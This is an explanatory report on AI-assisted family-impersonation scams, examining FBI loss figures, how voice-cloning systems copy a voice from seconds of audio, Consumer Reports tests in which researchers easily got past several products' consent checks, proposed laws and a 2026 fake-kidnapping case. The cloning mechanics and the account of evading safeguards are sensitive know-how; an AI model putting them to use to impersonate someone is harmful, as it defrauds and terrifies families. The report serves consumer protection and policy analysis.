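# AI impersonation of family members in scams: the FBI's June 2026 warning, the reported cases and the advised checks

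## What the FBI warned of in June 2026, and what its figures cover

In a distress scam, a criminal tells someone, usually by telephone or text message, that a relative is in an emergency and that money will solve it. The criminal may say that the relative caused a car accident and needs bail, or that kidnappers are holding the relative for ransom. The caller may play the relative, or may pose as a lawyer, a police officer or a captor and let the target hear a few seconds of someone crying. The criminal demands payment at once, before the target has time to check the story. A distress scam that targets a grandparent is usually called a grandparent scam. A ransom demand for someone who has not been kidnapped is called a virtual kidnapping.

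None of this requires artificial intelligence. An accomplice who sobs into a bad telephone line can pass for a grandchild, and criminals used this method long before AI tools were any good. AI can make the imitation better. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Either can serve as proof of life, which is a voice, photograph or video that real or pretended kidnappers offer as evidence that a captive is alive. Criminals can combine these with caller ID spoofing, an older trick that makes a call display a false number. The usual defences are a call-back, which means hanging up and ringing the relative on a number already known, and a code word that the family has agreed in advance.

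In June 2026 several news outlets reported an FBI warning about AI fraud, with impersonation of family members among the examples. In covering the warning, they cited a figure of nearly $900 million. Only a small part of that sum involves scams about relatives, and it is hard to establish how much from what the FBI has published.

### Where the warning came from

The warning began as remarks by Michael Machtinger, deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division, to the *Wall Street Journal*. Other outlets repeated them, including The Independent in *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-generated scams last year* (2026), published on 7 June, and Malwarebytes in *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026), published a day later. The *Journal*'s own article may be slightly older, because *FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report* (Schneier, 2026), a May post about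 the same FBI figures, linked to the *Journal*, and a reader complained about the paywall on 27 May.

The two outlets quote only two remarks by Machtinger, both general. Machtinger says that fraudulent messages created with AI "can look very official and very legitimate to even the most trained individuals", and urges people to report fraud because a report may help the victim and spare others. Machtinger does not mention relatives in either remark.

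The June warning does not seem to have been a formal FBI public service announcement, since none from that month about impersonated relatives is known. The announcements closest in time dealt with other matters. One from May, which the Texas Department of Public Safety included in a bulletin, concerned a criminal toolkit for getting into Microsoft 365 accounts. *The FBI warns that scammers are impersonating its agents to rob victims* (Komando, 2026) covered an alert of 20 July about criminals who pose as FBI staff. The formal notices that concern relatives are older. The FBI (2024) described the use of generative AI in financial fraud and advised people, among other things, to hang up and call back. On 5 December 2025 it published an announcement about altered proof-of-life pictures in virtual kidnappings.

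By June 2026, most of what the FBI had published on AI impersonation of relatives was in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, a statistical publication released in early April 2026. The Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, is the FBI office that collects the public's reports of online crime, and it publishes its totals every year. This edition was the first to detail losses to AI-related scams, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted on 7 April. The report covers relatives in part of one short paragraph. It describes distress scams in which criminals clone a voice to mimic a loved one, and it adds that the scam is spreading to other family members, close friends and other kinds of emergency.

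The rest of the June coverage came from reporters. The Independent ran Machtinger's remarks alongside the stories of victims who had spoken to other outlets. One of them, Deborah Del Mastro of San Francisco, sent $5,400 to supposed kidnappers after hearing what seemed to be her daughter's voice. The Independent first treats the use of AI in her case as a fact, but later says the voice was only "likely" a clone. A photo caption in the article also blames deepfakes and voice cloning for an Ohio case in which a 93-year-old woman reportedly lost $1.5 million to people posing as the FBI, but the article's account of the case doesn't mention AI. Malwarebytes lists kidnapping calls among the schemes that AI has "supercharged", but that too is the company's own summary. The FBI had not vouched for any of these stories, and naming an official near the top of an article makes them seem more authoritative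 than they are.

### What "AI-related" means in the count

In 2025 IC3 received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with reported losses of $893,346,472. They accounted for 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints IC3 received that year and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

The FBI calls "AI-related" a descriptor, a tag added to a complaint in addition to its crime type. A mention of AI is enough, since the tag is defined as "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and apply the descriptive data, but the definition does not require them to establish that anyone used AI. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* correctly states in its first sentence that the complaints "contained references to" AI, though its headline goes further. The Independent made the much stronger claim that the money was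 "stolen in scams that incorporated AI".

The FBI also breaks the AI-related complaints down by crime type. The rows that matter most here are these, with the average loss worked out from the FBI's numbers:

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632,041,188 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30,256,592 | $224,100 |
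| Confidence/romance | 626 | $19,041,653 | $30,400 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7,061,628 | $27,200 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2,940,642 | $1,700 |
| Sum of all 26 listed types | 13,496 | $798,559,009 | $59,200 |
| FBI's headline total | 22,364 | $893,346,472 | $39,900 |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million that Americans lost to AI scams. The FBI describes the typical victim of this fraud as someone who has seen fake celebrity endorsements or has been chatting with a scammer who uses AI to run thousands of conversations at once. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick firms into wiring money, is a distant second. Phone calls impersonating family members therefore make up only a small share of the total.

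### How much of it concerns relatives

The FBI classes grandparent scams as confidence and romance fraud, which covers any case where a victim is tricked within a supposed romantic, friendly or family relationship. Losses in that category that the FBI considers likely to be connected to AI came to just over $19 million. In the same paragraph, the FBI explains distress scams and voice cloning and gives the only figure it has published for them: "Victims claimed losses over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams."

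Five million dollars is about 0.6% of the headline sum. It is also ambiguous, and there are two ways to read it:

- It may be a part of the $19 million. The sentence stands in a chapter on AI in cybercrime, directly after a description of cloned voices, so this is the natural reading. The $5 million would then be losses to distress scams whose victims mentioned AI.
- It may cover all distress scams reported to IC3, with or without AI. Elsewhere in the chapter the FBI attaches a qualifier to its sums, such as "involving AI" or "with a reported AI-nexus", and this sentence has none. On this reading the losses in cases where anyone mentioned AI would be smaller than $5 million, by an unknown amount.

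SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* discusses cloned voices and then immediately gives the $5 million figure, so readers will think scammers took that money using cloned voices. Neither reading of the figure supports that. Even on the first reading, the figure covers complaints that refer to AI, and the victim's belief may be the only evidence that a voice was cloned. The FBI also doesn't say how many complaints the $5 million covers, so nobody can tell whether it came from a few dozen large losses or several hundred small ones.

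IC3 also gives each complaint only one crime type. It classes the grandparent scam as confidence and romance fraud but has no assigned category for virtual kidnapping. The FBI defines extortion as taking money through intimidation, which may include threats of physical harm, and virtual kidnapping fits that definition well. If a parent paid a ransom for a daughter who was safe at work, the complaint could be counted as extortion, and the $5 million might then exclude it. A bail call from a fake police officer could be counted as government impersonation.

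Virtual kidnappings counted as extortion can account for at most $2.9 million in reported AI-related losses, though, because that is the total for all 1,764 AI-related extortion complaints. Most of those complaints probably concern sextortion, where a criminal threatens to publish sexual pictures of the victim. IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, compared with 89,129 extortion complaints in total. If the AI-related complaints have a similar make-up, virtual kidnappings are a minority of them.

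The FBI's data do not allow a good estimate of what reported family scams with AI cost in 2025, but they do allow a generous upper limit. If every AI-related complaint under confidence and romance fraud, extortion and government impersonation had concerned a relative in a made-up emergency, which was certainly not the case, the losses would come to $29 million, or 3.3% of the headline sum. A much higher figure would be hard to defend, with one reservation about the tables.

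### Rows that do not add up

The crime types in the AI tables do not add up to the headline totals. The 26 rows sum to 13,496 complaints and $798,559,009, which leaves 8,868 complaints (40% of the total) and about $94.8 million that no row covers.

This is odd, because the FBI writes that the AI descriptor becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type, so every AI-related complaint should have one. The tables for all online crime have a similar gap. Their listed types add up to 768,452 complaints against a stated total of 1,008,597, which leaves almost a quarter unaccounted for. The FBI does not explain either gap in its appendices on definitions and data.

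In the AI chapter, 7,623 complaints mention both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses of $658.7 million. In the cryptocurrency chapter, the figures for complaints mentioning both are 8,712 and $741.6 million. This smaller mismatch suggests that the bureau drew its tables from the database in different ways or on different days. The FBI cautions that its statistics describe one point in time and may change as investigations go on, which might account for some of the difference.

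The 626 and 1,764 complaints in the table are better read as minimums for family scams, because some of the 8,868 unplaced complaints may also concern relatives. Even on the unrealistic assumption that all of the unplaced money and all of the $29 million were lost to family scams, they would account for only about $124 million, or 14% of the $893 million headline sum.

### Why the count could be too low

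IC3 counts only what people submit to it, and most fraud victims submit nothing. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to correct for this with a 2017 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US Justice Department's statistical office. In that survey, about 14% of financial fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. If one victim in seven reports, the true loss is about seven times the reported one, so the federation multiplies all the FBI's loss figures by 7.1, which gives $6.3 billion for AI-related crime.

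The same multiplier would turn $5 million in distress scams into about $36 million. The federation also mentions studies with reporting rates of 4 to 5%, which imply a multiplier of 20 to 25 and would give $100 million to $125 million. These estimates are very rough. The survey predates cheap voice cloning and covers financial fraud in general, and victims of a fake kidnapping may well behave differently from victims of a bad investment. They might be more willing to report because they did nothing that looks greedy, or they might tell the local police and never hear of IC3. The multiplier also assumes that unreported losses are on average as large as reported ones, so seven is too high if people are more likely to report big losses.

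The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, estimates that people aged 60 and over actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to scams in 2024, depending on the method, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. That is 4 to 34 times the $2.4 billion reported. Under-reporting is surely large, but an estimate that varies eightfold with the method is weak evidence in an argument about one kind of scam.

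Victims may also fail to notice the AI. Investment fraud losses exceeded $8 billion in total, but complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million of that. The FBI infers that many victims must not realise how far AI was involved, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* repeats the point. The conclusion may be true, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because the gap would also exist if most investment scams did not use AI.

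### Why it could be too high

The definition includes complaints where AI played no part in the deception. A complaint refers to artificial intelligence if it describes a bogus fund that promised profits from "AI trading", or if the person merely suspects that a chatbot wrote a clumsy message. Some people also file more than once. The FBI removes duplicate losses where it can but warns that duplicate complaints may remain.

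Victims of distress scams have especially little evidence of whether AI was used. A mother hears a crying voice that sounds like her son for a few seconds, usually without recording it, and learns an hour later that he was at work all along. She may mention voice cloning in her complaint if she has read about it, but otherwise she may conclude that an actor fooled her. IC3's count can therefore differ even when the calls are identical, and news coverage of cloned voices can raise the number of AI-related complaints with no change in what criminals do.

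Mistakenly attributing scams to AI raises the count, while victims' failure to notice AI lowers it, and nobody has measured either effect. Multiplying the count to adjust for under-reporting corrects neither, because it scales up the mistaken attributions along with the correct ones.

The figures also cannot show a trend, because IC3 did not use the AI descriptor in 2023 or 2024 and there is no earlier number to compare them with. Jake Braun, who runs a cyber policy programme at the University of Chicago, told the *Journal* that these are the lowest AI complaint numbers "we are ever going to see", which is a reasonable forecast but not something the figures show. IC3 does have a long series for online crime as a whole, but even there, FBI agent Keith Custer allowed in WMAR's *You're on a hit list* that some of the doubling in losses over three years "may be new reporting".

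### Older victims, and the counts kept by others

People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and reported losses of $352,496,231. That is 14% of the complaints and 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. The average suggests that most of the money was lost to large investment frauds rather than to fake requests for a grandchild's bail. The FBI does not split older people's AI-related losses by crime type, so the share lost to grandparent scams is unknown. AARP, the American association for older people, correctly reports the $352 million, but does so directly after a sentence about voice cloning in "family in distress" calls and deepfakes in investment schemes. The figure covers AI-related complaints of every kind. It also leaves out anyone who did not state an age, since IC3 does not require one.

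The FTC's data might have filled some of these gaps, because the agency keeps its own database of fraud reports and groups them by whom the criminal pretended to be. For 2025 the FTC (2026) counted more than 1 million reports of imposter scams, with losses of $3.5 billion. In a release of 15 June 2026, the FTC attributed nearly $1 billion of those losses to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government. It gave no figure for people posing as family or friends. The remaining $1.6 billion or so can't be used as an estimate for that group because it covers every other sort of imposter, including romance scammers. The FTC also did not say in either publication how many of the reports involved AI.

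Most reports of imposter scams to the FTC are of failed attempts. Quartz (2026) reported that roughly four in five people who told the FTC about such a scam had lost nothing, and that the median loss among the rest was $700. If distress scams are similar, the number of families who receive such a call is several times the number who pay.

Fraud.org, a consumer complaint service, provides the closest thing to a published count of impersonated relatives for 2025. Its *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) ranks "Family/Friend Imposter" eighth, with 1.6% of complaints, a median loss of $434 and a change of minus 1.3% on the year before. The category covers every method, from text messages to cloned voices, and people who complain to one service are not a representative sample of the country. Still, a surge in these scams caused by voice cloning during 2025 would probably have left some trace in these figures,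 and they show none. Criminals could have switched from actors to cloned voices while the total stayed stable, since that changes the method and not necessarily the number of calls.

Better official figures seem unlikely soon. In April 2025 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that federal agencies work towards a common definition of scams and a government-wide estimate of their cost. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations, and the FTC neither agreed nor disagreed with those addressed to it.

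## How a relative's voice is copied from a short recording

A mother who tells the FBI that a scammer cloned her son's voice is usually going by what she heard. How likely she is to be right depends partly on what cloning software can do with recordings of him that a stranger could find, and what it still does badly.

A voice-cloning program has already learned how people in general speak, so a recording of a particular person only has to supply what is distinctive about that voice. A few seconds can be enough for a recognisable copy. Earlier speech synthesis needed dozens of hours of recordings from one speaker, or hundreds of hours from several.

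### From a sample to new speech

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, gave one of the clearest public accounts of the process when they described VALL-E, a research system built at Microsoft. VALL-E is old by the standards of the field, but *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes the same sequence of steps as typical of later systems:

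1. Engineers train a model on many speakers. Wang and colleagues used 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings by about 7,000 people.
2. A second program, called a codec, turns the short sample of the target voice into numbers. VALL-E's codec cuts each second into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight numbers, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800 numbers. The first number in each slice captures broad properties such as the speaker's identity, and the other seven add finer detail.
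3. The model receives these numbers together with the text to be spoken, which software has broken down into basic speech sounds. It then predicts the numbers that would follow if the person in the sample went on to speak that text.
4. The codec runs in reverse and turns the predicted numbers into sound.

Wang and colleagues trained the model to maximise the probability p(C | x, S), where C is the grid of numbers for a real recording, x is the series of speech sounds in it, and S is the grid for a sample of the same speaker. The model copies a new voice without retraining, by continuing from the sample much as a chatbot continues a piece of text in the same style. Some other systems work on the same principle but condense the sample into a single list of numbers that describes the speaker.

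Wang and colleagues also tried leaving the sample out of the main prediction step. A speaker-recognition program, which scores how alike two voices are from −1 to 1, then gave the output 0.236 instead of 0.585. The rate of wrong words stayed at 5.9%. The system therefore takes the words from the text and uses the sample to copy the voice.

### What carries over from the sample

Timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch, carries over best. Room acoustics also carry over, so VALL-E's speech had an echo when the sample did. Accents are copied less reliably. Wang and colleagues asked volunteers to rate likeness on a scale from 1 to 5. For audiobook readers, the clones scored 4.38 and real recordings scored 4.5. For speakers with more varied accents, the scores were 3.81 and 4.29. There were only six raters, but the larger gap for varied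 accents makes sense because the training data contained few such accents.

Crying is harder to fake. The speech model VALL-E reproduces the emotion in the sample, so an angry sample gives angry speech. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on recordings with five emotions but did not measure how well it worked. A criminal needs the relative to sound terrified, but the available recording is probably a cheerful holiday video.

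Companies that sell voice cloning have worked on conveying emotion. The antivirus company McAfee tried several products in April 2023 for *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023). Some struggled to convey the emotion of a sentence, while one offered control of emotion and inflection to customers who paid more. Two years later Surya Koppisetti of Reality Defender, a firm that sells deepfake detection, described generated speech as potentially "very expressive in its emotions", according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. This is an expert's impression, not a test result, and it doesn't establish whether a clone sobs the way a particular person does. The target may not know how that person sobs, since few grandparents have heard an adult grandchild cry recently.

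The speech habits in a copied voice mostly do not come from the sample. The criminal chooses the words, and stress and pace vary partly at random. When Wang and colleagues generated the same sentence twice from the same sample, one version was faster. In another pair, only one version stressed the word "must". McAfee's researchers found that people with an unusual pace or rhythm were harder to copy.

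*Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the non-profit product tester Consumer Reports, describes a New York woman who got a call from someone who sounded "exactly like" her grandson. The caller greeted her as "Gramma", and she knew at once that it was someone else because her grandson calls her "Gramma Beth". Nobody established whether the voice was a clone, but even a perfect clone would have made the same mistake, because cloning copies the sound of a person's voice and not their choice of words.

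### Where "three seconds" comes from

News articles often say that a scammer needs only three seconds of audio. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) gives the figure as "about three seconds" for "a full clone" and credits McAfee. The June Fox News article *AI voice scams can clone your family’s voice* (Knutsson, 2026) states the number as fact.

McAfee's evidence was thin. In its 2023 report, the company's researchers used a free tool to copy one colleague's voice from "three to four seconds" of speech, and they estimated an 85% match. They judged the likeness themselves, so the figure does not mean that the clone would fool 85% of listeners. Their scale counted less than 60% as low, 60–85% as medium and 85% or more as high, which puts 85% in both the medium and high bands. The press release described the sample as "just three seconds" but kept the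 words "in one instance", which later coverage dropped.

The same report says that better clones needed more audio. The team got a higher-quality clone after recording 100 prompts, and reached an estimated 95% match only by training on additional audio files. People who cite the three-second figure rarely mention these details.

Separate research also supports the three-second figure. Wang and colleagues used three-second samples as standard in their tests, and they cite 2018 experiments that had already got good results from samples of that length, though only for speakers similar to those in the training data. *VALL-E 2* (2024) also refers to three-second recordings and claims that the successor to their system matches human speech. Security companies have since endorsed the figure too, and Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) attributes it to the company's own researchers. So three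 seconds is a reasonable figure for a recognisable voice under good conditions, but longer samples help.

Wang and colleagues measured how much they help, using 108 speakers and the same recognition software:

| Length of sample | Clone's likeness to the speaker | Real recording's likeness to the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.382 | 0.546 |
| 5 seconds | 0.423 | 0.591 |
| 10 seconds | 0.484 | 0.620 |

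Part of the improvement comes from the scoring software, which also gives real recordings higher scores when it has a longer sample to compare them with. The gap between the scores for cloned and real voices hardly changed between three and five seconds, and narrowed from 0.17 to 0.14 at ten. Current systems would presumably score better at every length. At least one commercial product still requires a few seconds of audio. In July 2026 Speechify accepted clips of 5 to 60 seconds, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which asks regulators to investigate the company.

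The exact length of recording needed probably matters little for most families. In McAfee's 2023 survey of 7,054 adults in seven countries, 53% said they shared their voice online at least once a week. Someone who posts videos has published minutes of speech. The difference between three seconds and thirty matters mainly for people whose only public recording is a voicemail greeting.

### Why a telephone call makes it easier

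A traditional telephone line carries sound between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz. VALL-E's codec handles frequencies up to 12,000 hertz, so a telephone call removes much of the detail that could distinguish a clone from the real voice. Many mobile and internet calls now carry frequencies up to about 7,000 hertz, which is still less than a good recording. The target is also used to relatives sounding dull or distorted on the phone.

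This argument is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not test their clones over a telephone line. A telephone line does not hide an odd rhythm or a flat tone, because both remain audible without the high frequencies the line removes.

Flaws in a cloned voice are harder to notice in a few sobbed words. VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, and a speech-recognition program misheard 5.9% of the words in its output, against 2.2% in real recordings. Such errors would add up over a two-minute conversation, but a phrase as short as "Mum, help me" may contain none, and any that did occur would sound like crying. A sobbing person also doesn't sound quite like themselves, so the target has no exact memory to compare the voice with. According to McAfee's report, the match need not be close, because a frightened parent who expects to hear their child will fill in what is missing.

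All of this helps an impostor using their own voice as much as one using a cloned voice. The shorter and more distorted the speech, the less a criminal gains from cloning software, and the harder it is to tell afterwards whether anyone used it.

### A prepared clip, a converted voice and a talking agent

Criminals can use a copied voice in several ways, which would sound quite different to the person who answers the phone.

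The simplest method is to play a clip made before the call. The voice speaks a sentence or two and cannot answer questions. A target who asks one will hear silence, more crying or a reply that doesn't fit, and then another person usually takes over. Two of the accounts that Consumer Reports collected from its members follow this pattern. A parent in Minnesota heard what sounded like their daughter crying and making no sense until an "officer" came on the line. When a member in Indiana doubted the caller, the caller offered to let "Nate say a few words", and the voice sounded exactly like Nate. A scammer could make the same sort of call with an accomplice who can cry, so the quick handover is good evidence of a scam but does little to show that AI was used.

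Criminals can also type new sentences during the call for the software to speak. According to McAfee's report, an unexpected question forces them to generate a new response, which can cause unnatural pauses.

In live voice conversion, the criminal talks instead of typing, and software replaces the sound of their voice with the relative's while keeping the words. The criminal can answer the target, interrupt them and argue with them. A criminal who acts well can also sob convincingly, because the software keeps the timing and much of the emotion of their speech. The software doesn't change the criminal's phrasing or supply knowledge of the family, and it may leave traces of their accent. There may also be a slight delay, but ordinary mobile calls have those too.

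In September 2025, researchers at the security firm NCC Group called live voice conversion "a key requirement" for voice phishing, or fraud by telephone, and found the tools accessible to people with "limited technical and financial means". A US senator quoted the researchers in letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). Brookman told the Senate in 2025 that overseas criminals were already using live face and voice swaps in romance fraud and other scams.

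With an AI agent, no human has to speak during the call. Speech recognition turns the target's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech software reads it aloud in the cloned voice. Ben Colman, Reality Defender's chief executive, has described bots that keep call-centre staff busy with long, realistic conversations. His example involves attacks on companies, so it is weaker evidence about calls to families. A target might notice a regular pause before each reply. The answers might also be fluent but include invented details, because the model has only the facts someone gave it. Agents could make far more calls at once than a criminal who has to speak, but to impersonate relatives they would still need a separate recording and some family background for each target.

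### What six companies asked for before copying a voice

Brookman testified that in the vast majority of the frauds described to the Senate, criminals rely on commercial products, many of them free or cheap, rather than building their own software. The companies that sell voice-cloning tools could therefore stop some of these scams by checking whether the owner of a voice has agreed to have it copied.

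In March 2025, Consumer Reports tested voice cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The researchers chose tools that were free or inexpensive and that had different safeguards. They tried to use each one to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio, as any stranger could. The table combines Brookman's account of the results with a news report by NBC Miami.

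| Product | Proof of consent | Details needed for an account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar statement | More than a name and email | Researchers made a clone easily |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar statement | Name, email or both | Researchers made a clone easily |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar statement | Name, email or both | Researchers made a clone easily |
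| Lovo | Ticked box or similar statement | Name, email or both | Researchers made a clone easily |
| Resemble AI | Speech recorded in real time | More than a name and email | Researchers got round the check |
| Descript | Recorded statement of consent | Name, email or both | Check was somewhat effective |

Consumer Reports concluded that four of the six products lacked meaningful safeguards. Biometric Update mentions five with easily bypassed safeguards, presumably because it includes Resemble AI. A stronger consent check did not always come with better ways to trace customers. Descript had the best consent check but asked for little that would help police trace a customer, while ElevenLabs had a weak consent check but charged $5, and the payment could help trace the customer.

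Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the test used a small sample and relied on information from the companies themselves, some of which did not reply. Consumer Reports also chose the six for their variety, so "four of six" does not represent a share of the market. The result is still believable, because the news outlet Proof examined eight cloning platforms in 2024 and found that most made "little or no attempt" to confirm consent. It is less clear how much stricter checks would help, since McAfee had found more than a dozen cloning tools online by 2023, and a criminal whom one company turns away can try another.

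### The companies' answers, and a senator's questions

ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it was adding cryptographically signed metadata to its audio, a tamper-evident label in each file that records where the file came from. It said its safeguards also included customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA" and a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures.

Most of these safeguards do little to protect a grandparent. A phone call carries the sound but not the file's label, and blocking celebrity voices does not stop someone from copying a grandson's. A voice CAPTCHA could help, because it tests whether the customer is the person whose voice they want to copy. But Consumer Reports found only a self-declaration in the product it tested. Both accounts could be true if ElevenLabs applied the stricter check to only some of its services.

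Some of Consumer Reports' own recommendations are better suited to family scams. It wants companies to make the speaker read out a unique script, to keep customers' credit card details so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio, and to block text containing phrases common in scams. A phrase filter could catch a request for bail money. It would be less likely to catch "Mum, help me", which might also appear in a film script, and there is no text to filter when a criminal uses live voice conversion.

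Speechify does not appear to have had a working filter of this kind in July 2026. In tests for its complaint, the Consumer Federation of America entered a script in which a frightened grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail, and the service read it aloud. The federation also reports that Speechify still relied on a ticked box and a script-reading step, and it describes the script-reading step as easy to evade. These are an advocacy group's allegations, and no regulator has ruled on them.

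In its complaint, the federation also responds to the main legal defence it expects, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what their users publish. The federation argues that Speechify falls outside this protection because its software creates the audio and does not merely host it. This is open to dispute because users supply the text and the sample.

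Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, had put similar matters to the industry three months earlier. On 16 April 2026 she wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. VEED had not been part of the Consumer Reports test, and three companies from the test received no letter. Hassan asked, among other things:

- whether the companies detect phrases common in scams, and how often they update their lists
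- how they verify that a speaker consented, and whether they require audio recorded in real time
- how many customers they have banned for fraud, and when they inform the police
- how many attempts at cloning without consent they caught before the software had made the clone, and how many only afterwards
- how they prevent the cloning of children's voices, which ElevenLabs' terms forbid

The question about attempts caught before and after cloning is the most useful, because honest answers would show how well the checks work outside a test. ElevenLabs told Axios only that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on public figures and automated and human review. The other three companies did not immediately respond. Axios noted that nobody had accused any of the four of wrongdoing at the time.

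### The proposed federal law

In March 2026 Republican Tim Sheehy and Democrat Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced the AI Fraud Accountability Act in the Senate, and Vern Buchanan and Darren Soto introduced a companion bill in the House. According to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*, the bill would make it a crime to use a "digital impersonation" in interstate or foreign communications with intent to defraud, punishable by up to three years in prison. The definition covers convincing imitations of real people, as well as invented people whom the criminal presents as real. The law would also apply to offenders abroad.

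A scammer who takes money by telephone is already committing wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison under federal law. The new offence would add little to that punishment, although prosecutors might find it useful where they can easily prove the use of AI, which will be rare when the victim has no recording of the call. The bill's other parts may matter more. The FTC could treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, would have to convene a working group within 30 days and publish best practices for detecting, preventing and tracing such impersonations. As Biometric Update describes it, the bill would not require cloning companies to check consent.

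There was still no national law aimed specifically at deepfake scams on 29 July 2026, when Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, addressed the Senate's committee on ageing (*Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, 2026). He pointed out that regulators can use existing law, since using AI does not make an illegal act legal. However, the FTC rule that has prohibited the impersonation of businesses and government bodies since April 2024 does not cover individuals, including relatives. The FTC has proposed extending the rule to individuals, which Ferraro still described as a proposal. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* called for the agency to resume work on the extension.

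## Kidnapping calls: Deborah Del Mastro in 2026 and Jennifer DeStefano in 2023

Ferraro was one of five witnesses at the Senate Aging Committee's July 2026 hearing, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). Another was Deborah Del Mastro, a retired musician and actress from Martinez, California. Eleven weeks before the hearing, she had wired money to Mexico because she believed a drug cartel was holding her daughter. Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, received a very similar call in January 2023 and paid nothing. She testified to a different Senate committee later that year.

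Both women recognised their daughter's voice and came to believe that criminals had copied it with AI. There is no known recording of either voice, and nobody has published a forensic analysis. Whether AI was used must therefore be judged from what the two mothers heard and how well other explanations fit the calls.

### Five and a half hours on the telephone

Del Mastro (2026) describes the call in her written testimony, *The Worst Day of My Life*. Her phone rang at 10:22 a.m. on 14 May, while she was at breakfast, and showed a local number with no name. A man asked who she was. When she asked who he was, he said he had her daughter there and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. He then put on a woman, crying and panicking, who told Del Mastro she was sorry. Del Mastro had no doubt that it was her 37-year-old daughter, Sarah.

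The man then said that he had ten pounds of cocaine in his car, that Sarah had seen a deal, and that his boss had told him to take her. He demanded $20,000 and threatened to sell Sarah if he didn't get it. He also told Del Mastro to keep her phone charged, because if they lost touch she would not see her daughter again. Del Mastro dressed quickly and left the house with the man still on the line. On her way out she mouthed to her husband, Paul Cicco, that someone had kidnapped Sarah, but he could tell only that it was serious.

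The man first demanded $2,500. Del Mastro had $2,000, which she sent by MoneyGram from a Walmart in Martinez, and she texted him a picture of the receipt. He claimed the transfer had failed and said she would have to send it again and get the difference back later. She didn't have the money, so he asked for the missing $500, which she had in another account. She couldn't send it from a Safeway, so she sent it from a Walgreens. He had told her not to talk in the shop and to leave the line open so he could hear everything.

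In her panic, Del Mastro had locked her keys in the car, and she had to ask her husband to collect her. The man could now threaten them both and demand money from a second set of bank accounts. Cicco sent $1,700. After that payment, about four hours into the call, the man let Del Mastro speak to "Sarah" again, and the voice said very sadly that she was sorry and loved her mother. Then a second, harsher man came on and threatened the whole family. One of the men demanded another $2,000, which the couple bargained down to the $1,200 they had left. In all, they sent $5,400 in four transfers, a little over a quarter of the original demand.

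That afternoon the man kept changing where he said he would release Sarah. He named a Safeway in Martinez, a Walmart in nearby Pittsburg, a Lucky supermarket in Martinez, and then the Pittsburg Walmart again. Finally he said Sarah was at the front entrance and told her mother to call her. Del Mastro jumped out of the car, found nobody there, and called Sarah, who answered quietly that she was at work.

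The caller ended the deception himself after the money had run out. In *Support for Deborah and Paul After a Terrifying Scam*, a fundraising appeal she wrote soon afterwards, Del Mastro says the $5,400 was everything the couple had in their savings and current accounts. The appeal matches the testimony on the date, the total and the length of the call. It differs on small points, such as whether the cartel story came before or after the question about panic attacks, which is normal for someone recalling a day like that.

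Some press reports of the Del Mastro case need correcting. *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News article, describes her as a San Francisco woman, as The Independent later did, and gives $5,400 as the sum demanded. NBC Palm Springs' *FBI Warns of Surging AI Voice Cloning Scams* (2026) calls her Debra. *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026), the first report of the case, from the San Francisco station KGO, says the release was to be at a grocery store. The man named two grocery stores but finally chose the Walmart.

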